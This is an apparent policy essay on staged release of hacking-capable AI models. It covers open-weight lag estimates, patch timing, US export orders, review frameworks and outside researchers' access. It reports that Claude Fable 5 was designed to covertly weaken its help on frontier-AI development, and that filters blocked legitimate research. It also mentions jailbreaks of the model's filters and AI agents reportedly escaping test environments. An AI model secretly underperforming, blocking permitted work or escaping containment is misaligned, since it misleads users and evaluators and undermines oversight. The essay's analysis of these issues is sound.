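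Anthropic also expanded access quickly. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and someone soon found a jailbreak for its filters. Defenders had nine weeks between the Mythos announcement and the release of Fable 5, less than the 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a single flaw.

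In October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by opening three tiers of access to applicants and placing the Glasswing members in one of them.

### Measuring how long the head start lasts

A defender's head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model. They may bypass a closed model's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The open-weight lag measures how long that wait lasts.

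Raschka measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by counting back from the day an open-weight model's weights become public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither score had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate depends partly on its date. For other major releases, the lag ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

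To smooth out these jumps, Epoch AI averaged the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It got four months when it treated an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better, and six months when it required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall test scores | 3 months |
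| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall test scores, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's four-month figure. The October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and concerns GLM-5.3. It suggests open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the reverse for GLM-5.2. That model matched closed models about six months older overall and about four months older in hacking.

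The choice of tests explains some of these differences. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight developers may tune their models more to questions that everyone can see. Old tests are also a poor guide to new models. SemiAnalysis recounts that simple multiple-choice questions were enough to separate the leading models in 2023, but such a test shows no lag once all the models answer nearly every question correctly.

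These measurements leave out most internal models. If a developer gives defenders a model months before selling it, the defenders' head start is longer than the published lag. Someone planning a release should use the lag for the ability that worries them and prepare for the short end of the range, because overestimating the lag leaves defenders exposed.

### A repair that takes five months

Suppose defenders get a model at month 0, and their repairs take five months, including installation. That is realistic, since a fix released just inside the customary 90 days and installed over the next 45 takes about four and a half months from discovery.

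Suppose also that attackers can get round the safeguards on a general release. They then gain the ability when the developer releases the model or when an open-weight follower arrives, whichever comes first:

**exposed months = repair time − months until attackers have the ability**

The result can't go below zero. The table shows the months of exposure for three possible lags.

| General release | Follower at month 3 | Follower at month 4 | Follower at month 7 |
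|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Month 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Month 5 or later | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With a three-month lag, hospitals are exposed for two months no matter how long the developer waits. Holding the model back after month 3 doesn't protect them from attackers and keeps the model from honest users. Cutting the repair time to three months would eliminate this exposure. With a seven-month lag, the developer can release the model at month 5 without exposing anyone, and has no reason to wait until month 7.

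The early months of a delay prevent the most exposure, because fewer flaws remain unfixed in later months. If defenders fix flaws at a steady rate over the five months, waiting two months removes 64% of the total exposure and waiting three removes 84%. The US government's voluntary testing before release, which can last 30 days, would cover only a small part of a five-month repair period.

The open-source figures from Glasswing are much worse than this example. More than five months after the May count, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the reported flaws. At that pace, paying people to review and fix code would probably protect more systems than withholding the model for another month. A developer could also release the model more widely once a set share of important systems have installed the fixes, and use the expected lag to set a latest release date so that slow repairs can't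 delay it forever.

### Whether withholding also slows followers

The example assumes that followers catch up on the same date whatever the developer does. But if they learn by training on a released model's answers, the lag starts at the release. With a three-month lag, a model released at month 2 would then have an open-weight equal at month 5, just as the repairs finish. If the original model's safeguards held until then, the hospitals would not be exposed.

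Some evidence suggests that followers copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their suggestion is not proof, and the model's developer, Z.AI, did not respond to Axios.

There is also evidence that followers can advance without copying. The newsletter Interconnects attributes Kimi K3's strength to Moonshot AI's good execution of known methods, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Such training can use another model's answers or the company's own data, so the report does not show whether GLM-5.3's gains depended on copying.

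The release of Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether restricting access to a model slows competitors, since ordinary users could not train on its answers. OpenAI still released a model with a large jump in hacking ability sixteen days later, too soon to have copied it. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed Z.AI's GLM-5.3 close behind American models at hacking. But Fable 5 had been on sale for most of the summer, and Z.AI could have learned from it.

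Withholding a model probably slows followers that depend on copying it but does little to stop a well-funded rival that is already close to matching it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Defenders should plan as if withholding will give them no extra time.

### Who is served last

By June, about 200 organisations had access through Glasswing, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The first named partners included some of the world's richest companies. The second group came from more than 15 countries, so most countries had no organisation in it.

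The best argument for this order of release is that fixing one software flaw can protect many people who never use the model. Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software others rely on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

But a clinic in a poor country still has to install each fix, and it may run old equipment or software written by a small local firm with no access to the model. The places that get the model last are often the slowest to install fixes, so they may be unprotected when the head start ends. A fair schedule would therefore include money and technicians for installation as well as access to the model.

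Admitting more defenders earlier adds risk because each added organisation is another possible leak, as The Next Web notes. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that a small group of unauthorised users got access to Mythos in April. A developer that follows with an open-weight model lets anyone use it without waiting to be admitted. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but the weights would help attackers as well as those maintainers.

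### Faults from hurried repair

Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing and deploying fixes. That leaves attackers less time, but it also gives staff less chance to notice that a fix breaks something else. An update that stops a hospital's records system can do as much harm as an attack.

In November 2026 a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

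One confirmed case can't show how often this happens, but it does mean that the five months in the example should include time for testing. A hospital could install fixes for actively attacked systems within hours and try less urgent ones on a few machines first. A longer head start allows time for this, which is another argument for delay.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the US government first, and did not publicly name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist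 quantum computers.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Here the companies are withholding knowledge as well as models, and the problem is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug. If an algorithm is weak, everyone who uses it has to replace it, including in medical devices and other equipment that people rarely update. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Most hospitals have fewer technical resources and will probably take longer.

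Secrecy is useful here because attackers could use a published method immediately. But two companies found the weaknesses independently, so others may find them too. Public open-weight models trail public closed ones by a few months, and nobody outside the companies knows how much further the open models trail these unreleased ones. If the weaknesses affect encryption, secrecy also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and could decrypt later.

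The missing details make it harder for defenders to set priorities. A hospital can't tell which of its systems use the affected algorithms, so it has to list all its cryptography and start with whatever protects the data that must stay secret longest.

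## Deciding who may restrict access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own not to sell Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking. In June the US government barred foreigners from using the model's successor. Either decision could leave a hospital without a tool that others had, and neither was based on a law written for AI models.

A restriction can come from a developer applying its own policy, from a government acting case by case, or from a law with published criteria. A hospital that lost access would want to know the same things in each case:

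- what gives the decision-maker the right to restrict the model
- how dangerous a model has to be before that happens
- how long the restriction can last
- whether anyone has to explain it
- who can overturn it
- whether rival models and foreign users get the same treatment

### When the developer decides

A developer's right to withhold a model comes from owning it and from the contract its customers accept. The developer can act within hours and usually knows the model better than any official does. Anthropic and OpenAI publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, but each company writes its own, judges whether a model has crossed them and can revise them. Customers who are refused access, such as applicants who fail OpenAI's identity check, have little recourse.

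A developer also has commercial reasons to prefer certain partners, because it competes with some of the companies that want its models and sells to others. It controls only its own product, so Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back did not stop OpenAI from selling GPT-5.5. The basic argument for giving a government some say is that people who never signed a contract with either company bear much of the risk when a developer judges wrongly.

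### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The review has four parts:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
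2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so a public launch could come much more than a month after the review starts.

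The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help the small hospitals that developers' partner lists tend to leave out. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes it is unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

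One clause in the order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. According to the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The disclaimer covers only that section and leaves intact the powers that agencies hold under other laws, such as export controls. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights in court, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer.

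The Congressional Research Service also saw safety gaps in the scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find a problem. Collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would also give hackers a new target.

### The export order of 12 June

Ten days after the executive order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable went on sale.

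This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export. If Anthropic had kept Fable available only to Americans, a US hospital would have had to stop its foreign doctors from using the model and check whether its records or scheduling software sent their requests to Fable in the background.

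The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company, the US and UK governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending Fable, and outsiders could not tell whether its account was fair without seeing the government's evidence.

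The order's scope matched the danger poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Taken literally, the order would have let a gang in Texas use Fable but not a hospital in Toronto. The department probably relied on export controls, which are aimed at foreigners, because that was the power it had. With a power designed for faulty safeguards, the government could have switched off the risky functions for everyone and left the rest of the model running.

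Critics also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the export order. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it tried to stop them from being used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the export order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Anthropic itself wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases, under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts.

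The Commerce Department first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms back onto Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". Anthropic had accepted conditions on models it had not yet built, and no public rule required its competitors to do the same.

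The order lasted eighteen days, which left little time for a court to intervene. Courts were still ruling on the supply-chain designation in August and September, months after the Pentagon imposed it. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A right of appeal does little for users of a new model unless a judge can hear the case within days.

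### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

On 26 June, while the export order was still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The government had requested the limited launch, and OpenAI told it who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

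OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no formal order to challenge. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the programme was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of the launch. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, but they did not need to, since a developer can work out for itself what might happen if it refused.

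On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were now deciding which organisations received new models from both companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources were right, the government could now veto partners, although the executive order describes joint selection.

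A security firm left off such a list could lose hospital clients to a competitor that was on it. The Center for American Progress describes a worse hypothetical, in which officials give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did, because neither the criteria nor the lists are published.

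Supporters of the industry were divided. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restrictions could make the United States lose its lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build with "a moving target". How much a review delays a release depends on when it happens. The best public closed model was about three months ahead of the best open-weight one in early December, so if a finished model had to wait 30 days for review, it would lose about a third of that lead. If the government tests a model while the developer is still finishing its own tests, the review may not delay the release at all.

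### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline for designing the review, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with staff from leading technology companies.

Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it would focus on the most advanced products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight or open-source models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

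There are practical reasons to exempt open-weight models. They have trailed the best closed ones, a voluntary American programme has little influence over Chinese developers, and small developers may lack the staff for a government review. But a developer can't take back open weights after releasing them, so testing beforehand is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If an open-weight model crossed the same classified threshold as Mythos, it would be strange to exempt it because of how its developer planned to release it. A better rule would exempt models well below the threshold, whether open or closed. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument, that banning open models is a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

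In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the preview. By 13 October the framework was still not public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question presumably matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

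There is little public evidence of how officials have applied the framework since. Anthropic reviews applications for its most sensitive tier of trusted access with the US government, so officials take part in some decisions about individual users. Anthropic and OpenAI both put stronger models on general sale in November, so if officials reviewed those models, they allowed their release. Outsiders cannot check whether the two companies had to meet the same threshold.

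### The case for discretion and secrecy

Officials sometimes have to act before they can prove anything. In an invented example, they hear on a Friday that a jailbreak may let anyone use a public model to attack hospitals. They think there is a 20% chance that the jailbreak is serious, in which case it would do $30 million of damage a day. Switching the model off would cost honest users $4 million a day, so it is worth doing if the chance is above about 13%. At 20%, the expected damage is $6 million a day, and officials should switch the model off at once. If tests over the weekend reduce the chance to 5%, the expected damage falls to $1.5 million a day, and they should switch it back on.

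A law that required a full hearing before a model could be switched off would be too slow in an emergency, but if the power to switch it off had no time limit, the model could stay off long after the reason had gone.

Secrecy also has good uses. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers copy it, and publishing the test questions would help developers prepare models to pass them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that companies might "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. Publishing tests based on what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers could also reveal how the agencies learned it.

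These reasons justify keeping the test questions and the evidence secret more than they justify keeping the rules secret. An examination board can keep its questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and how to appeal. The government could likewise publish which abilities it tests, who decides, how long a review can take and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI entirely on faith in institutions.

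The coalition that wrote to the White House argued that keeping the rules secret strengthens the biggest companies, because they have seen the rules and can plan around them. A small company building its first closed frontier model would have to guess. The record so far is more mixed. The two known interventions affected Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest developers, and the reported exemption would favour open-weight developers, many of which are smaller. The advantage to incumbents is clearer among customers, because officials may decide who gets a valuable place on an early-access list.

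### The July dispute over open-weight models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the American frontier, set off a separate argument in mid-July. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the White House could impose sanctions, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

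On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The letter urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models and appealed to the long tradition of building on others' work that produced open-source software. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to sign, since it sells chips to the people who run open models.

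Some accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its sales. Its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent this, because the most dangerous model might never be released. He is also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on large-scale copying of American models, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

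All three measures would also help Anthropic against its competitors. The effect of the third depends on what counts as passing. If developers have to show that they can monitor users and block misuse, no open-weight model can pass, so the test would effectively ban such models above a certain level of ability. If developers have to show that a model adds little danger even after hostile retraining, many open-weight models could pass. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

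Dean Ball, who had called the export order on Fable "cartoonish", argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, because companies earn less from a model when others give similar ones away. He expected that if open weights dominated, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value, and recommended keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. A contributor to Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Many governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a frontier model or afford to depend on a closed one, so they will build on whatever is open.

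The participants were partly answering different questions. A ban on Chinese models might protect American developers' income or keep hospitals from depending on a foreign supplier, but it would do little to protect those hospitals from criminals, who can download the same weights without a licence.

### What a ban could reach once weights are public

A government can stop a developer within its borders from releasing a model, but after the release it can act only on the people and companies around the model. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

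| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement before publication | Developers in the country | Models from other countries |
| Ban on using or hosting a published model | Hospitals, businesses, cloud services and download sites that obey | Private copies, criminals and users abroad |
| Sanctions on the developer | Its American customers, suppliers and investors | Weights already published |
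| Limits on chip exports | The developer's next model, and large-scale use abroad | Published weights running on chips people already have |
| Action against copying | Developers that train on a closed model's answers | Developers that use their own data |

American policy has long struggled with this question. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 export rule that controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public. Extending such controls to open models would require developers to check who their users are, according to Just Security. That would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States.

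A ban would also restrict defenders. If Hugging Face had obeyed one in July, its security staff could not have used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at the company, but an attacker with a copy of the model could still have used it.

The exporting country could also cut off the supply. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, hospitals that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it but would get no new versions.

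### Laws with published criteria

The European Union comes closest to a law of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is public and is the same for American, Chinese and French companies, so any developer can work out whether its model exceeds it.

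A published compute threshold can still be set at the wrong level, because training compute is only a rough guide to danger and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The Act's reach is also in dispute. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers that kind of testing. For a hospital in Lyon, the Commission's power over market access matters most, because the Commission could use it to withdraw a hosted model that the hospital relies on. If the model's weights were already public, the Commission would face the same limits as Washington.

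American state laws affect access less directly:

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). They cover disclosure and audits, not permission to release a model. They could still affect access, because a developer that has published its thresholds will find it harder to favour one customer quietly or to release a model that crosses them.

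The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The administration would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These protections would cover both open-weight and closed models and apply whatever legal authority the administration relied on. That would address the problem that arose in June, when a disclaimer in one order did not prevent action under another law.

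### How the three compare

| Question | Developer | US government, case by case in 2026 | Law with published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ownership and contract | Export law, or an informal request | A statute |
| Threshold | Its own, which it can revise | Classified | Public, but may go out of date |
| Time limit | None | 30 days for the voluntary review; none announced for the export order | Can be fixed in advance |
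| Reasons | If it chooses | No details in the June letter | Can be compulsory |
| Appeal | Rarely | Courts, probably too slowly | Can include a fast hearing |
| Equal treatment | Chooses its own customers | One company's models; all foreigners | Same criteria for every developer |

The law does best in this comparison partly because its column describes what a legislature could write, while the other two describe what companies and officials have done. A badly drafted statute could lock in a useless threshold for years or leave officials with as much discretion as before. A law also cannot replace the developer, which will usually learn of a fault first and can switch off its own model fastest.

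The strongest arrangement would leave routine decisions with developers and give the government an emergency power with a short time limit. If such a law had existed in June, the dispute over Fable might have gone like this:

1. Officials learn of the jailbreak and order Anthropic to disable the affected functions for all users, whatever their nationality.
2. Within two days they give the company written reasons and the evidence, in confidence if necessary.
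3. Anthropic tries to fix the fault, and an independent laboratory tests both the fix and the company's claim that other models can do the same thing. If the claim is right, officials have to treat those models the same way or drop the order.
4. The order expires after fourteen days unless a judge with security clearance extends it.
5. Once attackers can no longer use the jailbreak, the government publishes what it restricted, why and for how long.

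The periods of two and fourteen days are examples. The procedure would suit a hosted model, because the developer can switch it back on. An open-weight release would need its test before publication, under the same threshold, because an emergency order issued the day after would restrict only people who chose to comply.

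## Giving outside researchers and auditors access to closed models

An independent laboratory can check a developer's claims about a closed model only if the developer gives it access. The developer also decides what the laboratory can do with that access and sometimes what it may publish. Outsiders want access for two purposes, and an arrangement that serves one may be useless for the other.

Some outside researchers want to use a strong model to speed up their research. A biologist at a university hospital might want it to analyse data and write code, and may not care how it works. Others want to study the model itself, for example to find out why it confidently states falsehoods or whether its safeguards work.

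| What a researcher may need | To speed up research | To examine the model |
|---|---|---|
| Credits, and high limits on the number of requests | Yes | Yes, for tests with thousands of questions |
| The newest model | Yes | Only if that is the model in question |
| A version without safeguards | Only where filters block the field, as in biology | Yes, to measure what the model could do for an attacker |
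| Further training | Sometimes | Yes, to see whether safeguards survive it |
| The model's internal states | Rarely | Yes, for interpretability |
| A version that stays the same | Helpful | Yes, or nobody can repeat the result |
| Permission to publish | Rarely a problem | Yes, including for bad news |

### What research on a closed model can show

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions a researcher can draw from a closed model, meaning a service that takes in text and returns text but hides everything in between.

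| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce answers that people can check for themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explain behaviour by testing from outside | Only if they also get more information about its outputs | Yes |
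| Explain the internal workings | No | Sometimes; they may also need the training data or code |

Developers sometimes change closed models without announcing it. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023, and their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Developers also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the studies that used them.

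A closed service usually contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If a hospital finds that one service gives better medical advice than another, it can choose the better service, but it can't tell whether the model or the search tool made the difference.

Text-only access also makes it hard to measure a model's confidence, which a doctor using it for diagnosis needs to know. The usual methods rely on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which a text-only service doesn't show. Asking the model to state a probability is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the one it computed.

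Developers could fix much of this by keeping old versions available, letting researchers switch off the surrounding software, and showing the model's output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users choose an exact version and also guaranteed lasting access to it. Ordinary access doesn't include a model's internal workings, but a developer could let researchers study them on its own machines. Open weights solve more of these problems today, but a result about an open model such as Kimi K3 may not hold for a closed one such as Claude Fable 5.2.

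### When a developer secretly weakened its model's answers

Claude Fable 5 came with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. One paragraph disclosed that Fable would deliberately, and without telling the user, give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. The original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasted this with the visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation.

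According to the revised text of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. The company also gave a practical reason for hiding the limits, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests.

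*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a fierce reaction, including from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that critics also feared academics could no longer benchmark the model.

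Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share could be much higher for a laboratory that studies AI development. Suppose the laboratory gives Fable 500 AI engineering tasks, of which the model would normally solve 80%. If the safeguard secretly weakens a fifth of the answers, and the success rate on those falls to 40%, the laboratory will measure 72%. It will then underreport the model's ability in an area where safety researchers most need accurate results.

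Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguard visible, and the API now returns a reason for each refusal. A laboratory can therefore discard the affected results, but the restriction remains, so it still can't measure Fable's full ability at AI development without special access.

### Five causes of the model access gap

The gap between what a developer's staff and outsiders can use has several causes besides safeguards. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists five, starting with the one its author expected to matter most:

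1. **Non-release.** The developer never offers its best model to outsiders, or offers it only to groups such as the military or hardware suppliers.
2. **Delay.** Staff get a model months before everyone else.
3. **Safeguards.** Outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that staff don't face.
4. **Cost and limits.** Outsiders can't afford to run the model as much as staff do, or the developer caps their requests.
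5. **Missing ways to adapt the model.** Staff can train it further for their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

The post appeared while the US export order kept Fable 5 off the market. It gave perhaps a 10% chance that almost no one would be able to buy a later generation of models. Someone replied that AI companies need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing, and Anthropic and OpenAI both put stronger models on general sale in November. But by then some of their staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, so non-release still belongs at the top.

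The author was less worried about safeguards, having heard no complaints from outside safety researchers, but several soon complained in the comments. One who studies how to keep control of AI systems called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for that work. Another, at the research group Forethought, said Fable had blocked ordinary strategy research fairly often in about five days of use. According to another comment, Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the limits on AI development. These are only a few people's experiences with a newly launched model, but the post is about these people's access.

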